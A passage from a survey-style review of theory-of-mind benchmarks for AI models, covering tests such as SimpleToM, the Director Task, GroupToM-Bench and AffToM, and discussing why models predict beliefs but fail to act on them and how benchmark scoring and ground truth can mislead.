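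These results are good evidence that a model can predict what a partner will do and still fail to act on that prediction. They are weaker evidence about theory of mind, because a program that tallies past moves beats most of the models without representing any belief or desire. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since their definition covers any successful adaptation to a partner. They also discuss the objection that some users only want to know something like what a customer probably believes, and will decide what to do themselves. A test of literal theory of mind is enough for that purpose.

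### SimpleToM's three levels

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, test the step from belief to behaviour with everyday stories of two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story never says that the can is opaque or that Mary hasn't noticed anything. Each story comes with three questions:

| Level | Question | Correct answer |
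|---|---|---|
| Mental state | Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? | No |
| Behaviour | Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? | Pay |
| Judgement | Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? | Yes |

Language models wrote 3,600 stories in ten kinds of setting, including shops, hospitals and second-hand sales. Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three crowdworkers all judged valid in every respect. These are some of the scores in the 2026 version of the paper, in percent, where guessing would get 50%:

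| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-4o almost always said that characters like Mary were unaware of the problem, then called what they did unreasonable about 85% of the time. Its accuracy of about 15% is far below chance, so it wasn't guessing. It seems to have judged Mary by what the reader knows. The word "reasonable" alone probably doesn't explain the errors, because Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on the first three models in the table, and none exceeded 30% accuracy with any of them.

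No character in Mary's position ever knows the hidden fact, though, so the right answer is always "no" to the mental-state question and "reasonable" to the judgement question. The tiny Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on mental states, above the reasoning model o3-mini's 85.4%, but 49.3% on judgement. It is probably biased towards "no", and larger models may be too. Answering "no" to both questions could then explain part of the gap between mental-state and judgement scores. As with the violin task, the remedy is to add matching true-belief stories, such as one in which Mary opens the can and looks inside.

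### The Director Task

The Director Task, which the psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues introduced in 2000, requires participants to act on what someone else can see. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (August 2026) tested the nine models that also described the Frith-Happé triangles on a version of this task.

Each picture shows three coloured blocks on a table, with a person called the director on the far side. A partition hides one block from the director but not from the model. If it hides the largest block and the director asks the model to move the largest block, he must mean the medium one, which is the largest he can see.

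Each model saw 12 such scenes and answered without written reasoning. One prompt asked which blocks the director could see, and a separate prompt asked which block to move. A further prompt asked both questions in that order. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 12, based on three trials per scene:

| Model | Visible blocks, asked alone | Block to move, asked alone | Visible blocks, asked first | Block to move, asked second |
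|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **All nine (%)** | **71.3** | **12.0** | **63.9** | **59.3** |

The 12.0% comes almost entirely from Gemini 3.0 Pro. The other eight models moved the right block in 1 case out of 96. Guessing among three blocks would have given about 32. In 77.8% of all cases, the model chose the block that the director couldn't see.

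Two controls tested whether the models had misread the picture or the instruction. One removed the partition, and the other moved the director to the model's side of the table. In both, the right answer to "the largest" was the largest block in the picture. All seven models that took these versions got at least 11 of 12 right (Qwen and Kimi were too slow to include). So the seven could find the largest block and follow the instruction, and they failed only when the director's view differed from theirs. Adding a fourth block made little difference. Grok rose from 0 to 3 correct, and the other six scored the same as before.

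Asking about visibility first raised the score for moving the right block to 59.3%, but it did not help every model. The clearest example is Claude Opus 4.7, which correctly said what the director could see in 8 scenes but moved the right block in only 2. GPT-5.4's result is harder to interpret. It answered the visibility question correctly only 3 times in this version, so it often had no correct answer to act on.

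People make this mistake too. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison, the difference between the two scores was about 0.44 for adults and up to 0.72 for children aged 7 to 9. For the nine models it was 0.59. But this difference is a poor measure of success. Kimi K2.6 came closest to the adults, at 0.42, because it did badly on both questions, so anyone reporting a Director Task result should give both scores.

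The same problem affects the comparison with the triangles. Zhang and colleagues ranked the models by this difference and by how much their triangle descriptions differed from those of typical adults, and found a correlation of −0.19. With nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.75 to 0.55, so the two abilities could be strongly related in either direction or not at all. Since seven models never moved the right block, their ranking depends only on how well they answered the visibility question. The correlation is therefore almost no evidence about whether models that read intentions well also act on what others can see.

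### Choosing the same word as a partner

In the Director Task, one person gives an instruction and the other carries it out. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model see the same four words and must pick the same one without communicating, so each has to choose based on a prediction of the other's choice. A Schelling point is an option that people settle on without communicating because each expects the other to find it obvious.

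In one game, a copy playing a tailor and a copy playing a surgeon choose among *bicycle*, *scalpel*, *fabric* and *stitches*. The best choice depends on who knows what:

| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | Stitches | It suits both jobs |
| Only the tailor knows the other's job, and both are aware of this | Scalpel | The surgeon can't aim for a tailor's word, so the tailor has to adapt |
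| Neither knows the other's job, and both are aware of this | Bicycle | It favours neither job |

The July 2026 study ran 1,260 games with 14 models, using ten pairs of jobs and three prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two situations. In the second, most of the other models did so in 20% to 30% of games. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word only 6% of the time, so these models had some grasp of the problem. Their usual mistake was to choose *fabric* or *stitches* as the tailor, even though the surgeon had no reason to choose either. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless prompted to think about what the other player knew.

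In many failed games, the written reasoning described both players' knowledge correctly. This supports the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind, although Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge of the reasoning. Gemini also wrote the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage, because another model may associate the same words less strongly with a surgeon. Nobody has tried the games on people. The third answer is also debatable, because a clever tailor might see *scalpel* on the list, guess that the partner is a surgeon, and choose *stitches*.

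### Guiding and misleading with a body

In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) put two simulated characters in a room with two boxes, only one of which has a reward inside. One character, Marie, knows which box has the reward. The other has ten rounds to find out by watching her movements, gaze and facial expressions, and can question her every third round. The same model controls both characters. Marie wants either to help or to mislead the other character, and her instructions either allow or rule out reasoning about the other character's beliefs. Each of the four resulting conditions has 50 trials.

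A trial counts as a success if it ends as theory predicts. The other character should find the reward in three conditions, but go to the wrong box when Marie wants to mislead and can reason about beliefs. None of the 11 vision-language models did significantly better than 50% in any condition. The task is possible, since PCM-LLM, a system with a hand-built component for reasoning about minds, scored between 70% and 92%.

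Yan and colleagues found that most models playing Marie gave no clear signal with their movements and gaze. InternVL-14B gave one when Marie wanted to help, but the copy of the model playing her partner ignored it. In a trial with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, Marie said truthfully that the reward was in the light box. The partner acknowledged this, recorded no change in its preferences, and took a step towards the dark box.

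Some of the failures had little to do with reasoning about minds. Three models could hardly move the characters, and most of their trials ended with neither box open. Two models also played with a blank image, and neither did much worse, so they were probably making little use of the picture. The score for misleading also depends on the partner, since a model scores lower when its partner is good at spotting lies. The August 2026 study has no human scores, and it provides little evidence about the leading models because it covers only models with up to 15 billion parameters.

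### Whether better scores help users

If theory-of-mind benchmarks measured something that matters in conversation, raising a model's scores on them should make it better to talk to. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (May 2026), Gong, Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, using methods that had raised the models' scores on existing theory-of-mind tests. Two of the methods were prompts, including one that tells the model to take the user's perspective, and two were forms of extra training.

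In simulated conversations about maths, physics, code and documents, no method produced a statistically significant improvement. Gains in simulated emotional-support conversations were small. The best methods raised GPT-4o's average rating on one set from 7.37 to 7.58. However, extra training had drawbacks for Llama, and reinforcement learning lowered its rating for ethical conduct on another set from 5.92 to 5.52.

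The researchers then recruited 100 people online, who each chose a personal problem, such as academic pressure, and discussed it for three rounds. In each round they ranked unlabelled replies from different versions of the same model. Random ranking would give each of the four GPT-4o versions an average rank of 2.5. The perspective-taking version averaged 2.43 and the unmodified one 2.53. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between people's rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.015 for GPT-4o (p = 0.52) and 0.004 for Llama (p = 0.94).

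People could not reliably tell the versions apart. With about 50 people per model and only three rounds, the study could have missed a modest benefit, especially one that builds up over weeks. The result doesn't show that theory of mind is useless in conversation. The gains from extra training may come from practice with the format, as with ExploreToM's training stories, which would leave little real improvement to notice.

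### Whether the gap is only a matter of prompting

A natural reply to these results is that the models have the ability and merely skip a step. A person who has to answer in one word may also forget to ask what the director can see. The best evidence for this reply comes from SimpleToM, where Gu and colleagues tried several kinds of help. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Help | GPT-4o: behaviour | GPT-4o: judgement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: behaviour | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: judgement |
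|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 15.3 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| General instruction to consider everyone's mental state | 47.3 | 14.9 | 68.9 | 27.1 |
| Instruction to think step by step | 62.8 | 39.2 | 77.2 | 39.4 |
| Reminder of the model's own answer about what the character knows | 82.8 | 42.2 | 96.9 | 84.1 |

With the reminder and a tailored instruction to reason step by step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 97.1% over the whole test, so it could predict Mary's behaviour from what she didn't know. The Director Task suggests the same ability in the models whose performance recovered when they had to consider visibility first.

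But the reminder makes the task easier by identifying which fact about Mary matters. More reasoning alone often isn't enough. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox in which she has hidden a venomous snake. GPT-4o, told to think step by step, reasoned about what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, and predicted that they would call animal control. Its response never addressed whether the neighbour could know about the snake. GPT-5 reasons before answering without being told to, but it scored only 40.0% on judgement.

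A model can also have the right information and still not act on it. Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B its partner's actual next move in Rock, Paper, Scissors. Its regret fell from 0.44 to 0.24 per round, whereas a player who always used the information would have had no regret. More recently, Claude Opus 4.7 gave eight correct answers about visibility but then made only two correct moves.

The reply is therefore largely right about what some models can do, but less helpful to someone deciding whether to rely on one. A user who asks for help with an email won't first ask the model what the recipient knows. If the developer can add that question automatically and it works, the gap matters little in practice. The general instruction in the table was an attempt at this, but it had almost no effect.

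The gap is also not universal. Gemini 3.0 Pro made no mistakes on the Director Task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly as well in two of the three word-game situations. None of these six studies tested a GPT-6 model or Gemini 4, so we don't know how common the gap is among the best models of late 2026. Testers should ask the action question and the belief question in separate conversations. If the belief question comes first in the same conversation, it acts as a reminder and may make the model look better at using what it knows than it is without one.

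## Comparing the tests with natural group interaction

Most of the tests so far involve two people, or a few who take turns speaking in complete sentences. Someone in an unscripted group has to follow much more while also deciding what to say next.

### A meeting where everyone agrees aloud

Suppose four people at a small charity are choosing a date for a concert. Nadia, the director, wants to hold it in May. Tom, Priya and Leo each think May is too early. Nadia looks at Tom and asks, "You can book the hall by then, can't you?" Tom pauses, then tells her it should be fine. Priya takes this to mean Tom is in favour, so she agrees. Leo agrees too, but sends Priya a message under the table, "Are we really doing this?" Nadia announces that everyone is happy with May.

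In 1974, Jerry Harvey called the extreme form of this the Abilene paradox. Every member of a group privately opposes a plan but supports it in public because each assumes the others want it.

An observer has to work out whom Nadia is addressing, which depends on where she is looking. This problem doesn't arise when only two people are talking. The observer also has to weigh Tom's pause against his words, and to know that Nadia is his boss and whether people at this charity ever contradict her. If nobody does, Tom's "It should be fine" is weaker evidence of what he thinks.

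Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. By the end, it is common knowledge that all four said yes, but not that three of them have doubts. After Leo's side conversation, Priya knows about his doubts, but Tom and Nadia don't. Priya may come round to May under pressure, or she may keep her opinion and stop voicing it, and both would sound the same in the meeting.

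The table shows which parts of this scene each kind of test could pose:

| Part of the meeting | Moving shapes | Generated conversation | Synthetic video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia's "you" means Tom | No | Only if the text gives his name or her gaze | Yes, if she turns towards him |
| Tom opposes the plan he supports | Only as a goal, such as wanting to go elsewhere | Yes, as a private thought | Only as a goal, such as where to put an object |
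| Tom's pause casts doubt on his words | No | Only if the text mentions the pause | Only if the program adds one |
| Priya wrongly thinks Tom is in favour | Hard to show without speech | Yes | Yes, if the program records her belief |
| Only Priya has read Leo's message | No | Yes | Yes, with a caption for the message |
| Nadia has authority over the others | Only as a larger, stronger shape | Yes, if the text mentions her job | Yes, if the text mentions her job |
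| Priya gives in without changing her mind | Partly, if a shape follows and later turns back | Yes, with a record of her beliefs | Partly, through what she does later |

Generated conversations could include nearly all the demands of natural group interaction, but only by putting into words what people in the room would have to notice. The existing tests are also simpler than the table suggests. Characters in FANToM announce their departures, and the simulated people in the household videos have few goals beyond finding and moving objects. No test of the three kinds combines all these demands, and much of the difficulty of a real meeting comes from having to handle them together.

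### Four agents who talk and move

*ToM-SSI* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling, 2025) puts up to four agents on a small grid. Each agent starts with some of four pieces of information, such as the ingredients of a dish, and can hear only agents in neighbouring cells. A program draws the grids, writes the 6,000 questions from templates and computes the answers. GPT-4o supplied 121 social settings, such as a cooking class.

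In one task, an agent wants to learn what she is missing and share what she knows. The value of approaching someone is

value = number of things she can learn + number of things she can share

Suppose Ana knows about the bread and the salad, and Ben, in the next cell, tells her about the tomato. (The names and the exact ingredients are invented.) She can now approach Cleo or Dev:

| Ana's choice | If she heard Ben | If she did not hear Ben |
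|---|---|---|
| Cleo, who knows salad, tomato and meat | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Dev, who knows salad and meat | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

A model that overlooks how close Ana was to Ben will therefore predict that she approaches the wrong person. The researchers ask the model whether she heard him, what she still needs to learn and whom she will approach, and give credit only if all three answers are right.

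In another task, Ana wants Ben to learn something new but doesn't want Cleo to learn anything, and Cleo has just moved next to Ben. If Ana tells Ben something that neither he nor Cleo knows, he may pass it on to Cleo. Ana should therefore choose a fact that Cleo already knows but Ben doesn't. This problem cannot arise in a test with only two agents, but people face it when they decide whether to tell a secret to a friend who talks a lot.

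Twenty people got all three answers right 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the task. The vision-language models mostly scored below 30%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Part of the difficulty was visual, since GPT-4o did much better when it got the grid as text, especially on questions about who could hear whom.

ToM-SSI is closer to a group conversation because it has several listeners who each hear different things. But it leaves out doubt about what people want, since the prompt gives the attitude of the agent in question. Every agent also knows what the others knew at the start. ToM-SSI could not represent Tom's position in the meeting, because the model would read in the prompt that he was against May.

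### Groups that make bad decisions

*GroupToM-Bench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is built around cases like the concert. For 240 scenarios, experts in cognitive science and social psychology decided what each character privately wanted, added constraints such as a hierarchy, and wrote the correct answers. Language models then played the characters to produce the dialogue, and an image generator made one picture of each scene. Human reviewers checked the results and revised scenarios where the picture added nothing.

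The questions have seven levels, three about individuals and four about the group. These are the scores from the June 2026 paper:

| Subject of the question | Scoring | People | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's beliefs | Exact match | 91.7 | 76.7 | 78.9 |
| A person's desires | Exact match | 90.5 | 74.1 | 77.1 |
| A person's intentions | Exact match | 88.4 | 72.3 | 73.9 |
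| Hidden tension in the group | Exact match | 89.4 | 50.5 | 53.1 |
| Effects of hierarchy and other constraints | Model judge | 90.1 | 56.9 | 59.7 |
| What the group will do | Exact match | 89.2 | 45.0 | 48.3 |
| Why the group went wrong | Model judge | 88.1 | 61.0 | 64.2 |

People do about equally well at every level, while both models do much worse on questions about the group. The size of the drop depends on the scoring. Each exact-match question has four options, one or more of which are correct, and an answer with any mistake scores zero. Random guessing would get 1 in 15 right, or 6.7%. If GPT-5 judged each option separately with the same accuracy, its 45.0% on group outcomes would mean it judged about 82% of the options correctly (0.82⁴ ≈ 0.45), and its 76.7% on beliefs would mean about 94%. So a 32-point gap in question scores could come from a 12-point gap in accuracy per option.

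For the other two levels, GPT-5 compares each free-text answer with the experts' answer and scores it from 0 to 100, with partial credit. On 100 answers, its scores correlated at 0.76 with those of human experts. GPT-5 also graded its own answers, and Tang and colleagues accept that it may slightly favour its own style.

GPT-5's reported score is 21.0 points lower on groups than on individuals, averaged over all four group levels. The gap would be 26.6 points with only the exact-match group levels and 15.4 with only the judged ones. Because the average mixes two scales, the separate levels are more informative.

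Tang and colleagues also examined 100 wrong predictions by GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B about what a group would do. In 48% of GPT-4o's errors and 61% of Qwen's, the model predicted that the group would make a sensible decision. In the concert example, this would mean predicting that the group chooses a later date because three of the four people prefer one. Tang and colleagues conclude that models add up individual preferences and fail to account for the pressure that keeps people quiet. They suggest that safety training could also explain the errors, by making models less likely to predict that a group will fail.

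The choice of scenarios may also contribute. The experts deliberately marked decision points where adding up preferences gives the wrong answer. If few of the groups reach a sensible decision, a model that always predicted a poor one would score well without understanding the people involved. As with false-belief stories, the remedy is to add a matching version, in this case one where Tom, Priya and Leo really do like May.

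GroupToM-Bench resembles natural interaction more in its subject than in the material it gives the model. The model gets the characters' conflicting private states alongside the dialogue, so it may not have to infer that a character such as Tom objects. It sees only one picture, which can't show a pause or a change of expression. Removing the picture lowered people's scores by 4.0 points on average, GPT-4o's by 1.9 and Qwen3-VL-8B's by 0.5, so almost everything needed to answer is in the text. The scenarios also mostly follow Western norms, and Tang and colleagues expect deference and face-saving to work differently in other cultures.

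### Unwritten rules and changing minds

Groups also have rules that nobody mentions. In some groups of friends, the right reply to bad news is sympathy, and in others it is a practical suggestion. For *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) wrote 38 group chats in which the members follow such a rule without stating it. The model must write the next message, so it has to apply the rule as well as infer it. A model judge then decides whether the message follows the rule.

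When asked only to reply, eight models followed the rule in 33.2% of the chats on average. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 47.4%. A hint that the chat might contain a repeated pattern raised Claude Fable 5's score to 81.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 84.2%, but it hardly changed GPT-5.5's and lowered Mistral Medium 3.1's. Some models can evidently work out a group's habits but don't look for them unless prompted.

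The scores without a hint were bound to be low because the researchers discarded every chat in which Gemini 3 Pro, without seeing the examples, already answered the final message in line with the rule. This was a sensible way to exclude rules that a model follows by default, but it means that the 33.2% does not measure how often models would break the rules of an ordinary group.

Liang and Nakamura (2026), in *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue*, dealt with changing views by having a language model plan what four characters believe, feel and intend over five scenes, and then write dialogue to match. The questions are about what a supportive member of the group should say next and how it would affect the others. The correct answers come from the plan.

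GPT-4o scored 48.9%, compared with 76.6% for five graduate students. The students disagreed with the plan on nearly a quarter of the questions, perhaps because there are often several reasonable ways to calm a group down. Some of the models' errors may also have little to do with theory of mind. DeepSeek-V2 scored 4.2%, the score expected from random guessing with 24 options per question, so it may have failed to give answers in the required form.

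### Films and television

Acted scenes bring back people's faces, voices and shared history. *MOMENTS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduced more than 2,300 multiple-choice questions about short films, each with one correct answer among four options, covering seven kinds of mental state. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) reports that telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe what it sees, then the situation, then the relevant social norms raised its score on this test by 5 points.

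*MovieGraph-ToM*, by Gao, Wang and He, uses much longer material. Cuzzolin reports that it has 30 feature films and 65,600 questions. EgoToM (2025) uses egocentric video, filmed from the point of view of someone in the scene.

The most recent of these tests, *AffToM* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), concerns emotions that depend on other people's beliefs. It uses 258 videos from TikTok, its Chinese version Douyin, and YouTube. The videos average 6.1 minutes, and most are short dramas or clips from films and television series. In one, a wife sees a forged medical report and wrongly concludes that her husband is infertile. He thinks she feels wronged. Later, after watching her find the real report, he thinks she feels disbelief and guilt. The correct answer to a question about what he thinks she feels therefore changes during the video.

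Language models extracted the events, worked out who knew what, and wrote the questions and answers. A program then looked for questions that a model could answer without the video. It gave a text-only model the question and four options, and scored the spread of its answers by

spread = −(1 / log 4) × Σ p log p

where p is the probability that the model gives to each option. The result is 1 if all four get 25%, and about 0.12 if one gets 97% and the others 1% each. A low value means that the wording probably gives the answer away. Automatic filtering reduced 4,174 questions to 2,340, and human reviewers spent about 150 hours reducing these to 1,922.

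These are the multiple-choice scores, where guessing would get 25%:

| Respondent | Questions about one person's state of mind | What one person thinks another feels | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, video frames only | 71.7 | 52.1 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.5, with subtitles | 76.1 | 57.0 | 68.2 |
| People | n/a | 84.6 | 88.8 |

Some questions come in pairs that ask about the same feeling before and after a revelation. When models got only one question in a pair right, it was more often the later one. Hu and colleagues conclude that models use facts from later in the video that the character did not yet know. Models make the same kind of mistake on FANToM, so finding it in acted video is some evidence that it does not depend on the tidy format of generated dialogue.

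*SocialNLI* (Deo, Sanders and Van Durme, 2025) uses 243 transcripts from the comedy series *Friends* that were chosen for their sarcasm and irony. The transcripts average about five speakers and 25 turns. Language models wrote 5,320 statements about what the characters meant or felt, and crowdworkers rated the plausibility of 1,400 of them.

Hu and colleagues classify both AffToM and the short-film test as "real-world", but the real people on camera are actors following a script. A writer gives them a reason to speak, and they make hidden feelings visible enough for an audience. A director who wants viewers to notice Tom's doubts will cut to his face as he pauses, whereas someone at the actual meeting might be looking at Nadia. Short online dramas also include events that are rare in most people's lives, such as the forging of medical reports.

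### Nobody knows for certain what Tom thinks

A test with natural recordings would avoid these problems but create a harder one, because nobody could look up the correct answers. The writer of a generated meeting decides that Tom objects to May. To find out whether he objects in a real meeting, a researcher could ask people who watch the recording, ask Tom himself, or see what he does later.

Asking viewers is the easiest method, and researchers usually check the answers by measuring how far the viewers agree. But viewers can agree and still be wrong. Everyone who watches Tom say that May should be fine might conclude that he is in favour, because he was trying to give that impression. It fooled even Priya, who knows him. A test based on viewers' answers would then mark a model wrong for noticing his doubts. Viewers are least reliable when someone is successfully hiding something, which is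 also when theory of mind matters most.

Published agreement figures often measure something other than whether people independently reach the same answer. For AffToM, four computer science students rated whether each proposed answer was reasonable. Their intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81. This is the reliability of the four students' average rating, and corresponds to only about 0.52 for a single student. It is also easier to accept a reasonable answer than to come up with the same one independently.

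In a second, more informative check on AffToM, five graduate students separately answered the same 30 questions, and no two of them differed on more than three. They then answered 250 others, one student per question, and matched the marked answer on 222. People evidently tend to agree when they choose from the same four options, but this doesn't show what they would have written without options.

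The figures for SocialNLI show what can happen when the answers are ratings. Deo and colleagues acknowledge that they collected few ratings per statement to save money. For each statement, a model had to write an argument for it and an argument against it, and rate how likely each was. A formula combined the two:

plausibility = f(1 − a) / (f(1 − a) + (1 − f)a)

Here f is the rating of the argument for the statement and a is the rating of the argument against. With f = 0.8 and a = 0.6, the result is 0.73. The correlation between these results and people's ratings was 0.15 for GPT-4o, the highest of six models, and −0.14 for DeepSeek-V3.

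This is weak evidence for Deo and colleagues' conclusion that models understand social situations poorly, because people gave most statements similarly high ratings. The mean was 0.863 and the standard deviation 0.172, so a program that always answered 0.863 would be off by at most 0.172 on average. All six models had larger errors than that. With so little variation in the ratings, small disagreements among people matter a lot, and if two people barely agree on a statement, no model can closely match both. The formula may also have distorted the models' judgments, since nobody compared its results with ratings requested directly from the models.

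Asking Tom has different problems. He may not tell the truth if Nadia could read his answer, and if the concert fails, he may remember opposing it more strongly than he did. Asking him during the meeting would be more accurate, but it would interrupt the meeting and might prompt him to speak up.

His later behaviour is harder to fake but harder to interpret. If he takes two weeks to book the hall, he may be hoping that Nadia will change her mind, or he may be busy. Later behaviour is also weak evidence of what he was thinking when he paused.

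A possible compromise is to give real people private goals before they talk. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Mind or Message?*. Two models negotiated over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer. Each had a private table showing how many points every outcome was worth, so the researchers knew each side's priorities exactly. If four people in a meeting had such tables, their conversation would include real pauses, interruptions and glances, and researchers would know at least some of the correct answers in advance. However, the participants would be pursuing points, and might not care about them as Tom cares about the concert.

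### Real users or known answers

Researchers disagree about which of these problems matters more. In *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) criticise measuring language models with tests designed for people. They argue that some of these tests were already flawed when psychologists gave them to people, and that the flaws get worse when models take them. They want interactive tests that take account of users' preferences, needs and experiences.

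Someone who asks a model how to raise her doubts with Nadia needs help with her own meeting, and her next message will depend on the model's reply. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the short-film test uses single-turn multiple-choice questions with no interaction. A model could recognise every feeling in a film and still fail to notice that the user has misunderstood its advice.

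Bortoletto and colleagues defend synthetic tests, arguing that real-world tasks often require common sense that models don't fully have, so a wrong answer may not reveal anything about theory of mind. A model might misjudge Tom because it doesn't know how long it takes to book a hall. A mistake on a grid with four ingredients has fewer other explanations.

Rich material can also make a test too easy to meet the mentalizing condition. A model can match tears to sadness, or a wedding to happiness, without working out what anyone believes. It can also identify a liar from ominous music in a film before anything in the plot reveals the lie.

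The best evidence for this objection concerns words more than faces or music. In *SOCIAL CAPTION*, Mathur, Thumu and colleagues (2026) used Social-IQ 2.0, a set of one-minute videos of what they describe as real-world interactions. Qwen2-7B, a small text-only model, scored 64.6% with the transcript, compared with 25% for guessing and about 85% for ordinary people. The transcript alone therefore gave the model about two thirds of people's advantage over guessing. LongVA, a model of similar size that also saw the video, did not do significantly better. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.2% from the video without a transcript and 82.1% with both.

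Music can't explain any of these scores. Mathur and colleagues gave the models no sound, and AffToM's published scores are for video frames, with or without subtitles. Music will become a more relevant concern as more tests include audio.

Li and colleagues give another reason for insisting on known answers. Anyone who judged their models by how natural the conversations sounded would have overestimated them. The models reached an agreement in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, and the conversations read as if the two sides understood each other. But a model correctly identified the other side's top priority only 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 76.6% of the deals, the two sides missed the best outcome on an issue where they wanted the same thing.

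The researchers also gave a model a finished negotiation it had not taken part in, along with its own points table. When its table matched that of the person it was judging, it identified the person's top priority 66.6% of the time. When its table had the opposite priorities, this fell to 51.6%, although the conversation was identical. Its answers therefore partly reflected the priorities in its own table. Nobody could run this check on an ordinary recording, because the participants' true priorities would be unknown.

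The objection about shortcuts is a better reason to add controls to tests with natural material than to avoid such material. Testing a model on the transcript alone takes little effort, and AffToM shows that researchers can remove many of the questions that give away their own answers. The lack of known answers is a deeper problem, and asking users whether they liked a conversation doesn't solve it, because a user may be pleased with a model without realizing that it misread her boss.

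### Whether synthetic scores predict natural ones

No one appears to have published a study that correlates the same models' scores on synthetic tests with their performance in natural groups. The closest work is the user study by Gong and colleagues, which found no clear benefit from higher benchmark scores but covered only conversations between one person and one model.

Some indirect evidence comes from training. After Hu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on questions about other videos, mostly film clips, its score rose from 49.3% to 59.3% on AffToM, from 65.1% to 70.0% on Social-IQ 2.0, and from 43.8% to 50.3% on Hi-ToM's text-based stories. The model may have learned something about perspectives that applies to both films and puzzles. It may also have become better at multiple-choice questions generally, which a control test without people could have revealed.

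Across the 11 models tested in GroupToM-Bench, average scores on individual and group questions have a correlation of about 0.94, calculated from the published results. Models that rank higher on individual questions also tend to rank higher on group questions, though every model scores much lower on the group questions. But all the questions share the same scenarios, writers and format, which would raise the correlation.

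Comparing results across tests is less reassuring. On the CoMMET illustrated stories whose text contains everything needed, GPT-4o scored 82.5%, slightly above the human score of 81.0%. On the group levels of GroupToM-Bench, it scored between 47% and 53%, while people scored about 89%. The two tests use different scoring rules and human participants, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the contrast shows that it could be misleading to treat a human-level score on short stories as a sign of human-level understanding of groups.

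A proper study would need many models. If ten models took both tests and the scores had a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89. With 30 models, it would run from 0.31 to 0.79. Stronger models tend to do better at almost everything, so two tests can have closely correlated scores without measuring the same social ability. The models should therefore also take a test of ordinary video understanding, with questions such as what someone picked up or who left the room. The study could then check whether the synthetic score still predicts the natural one among models that are equally good at following a video.
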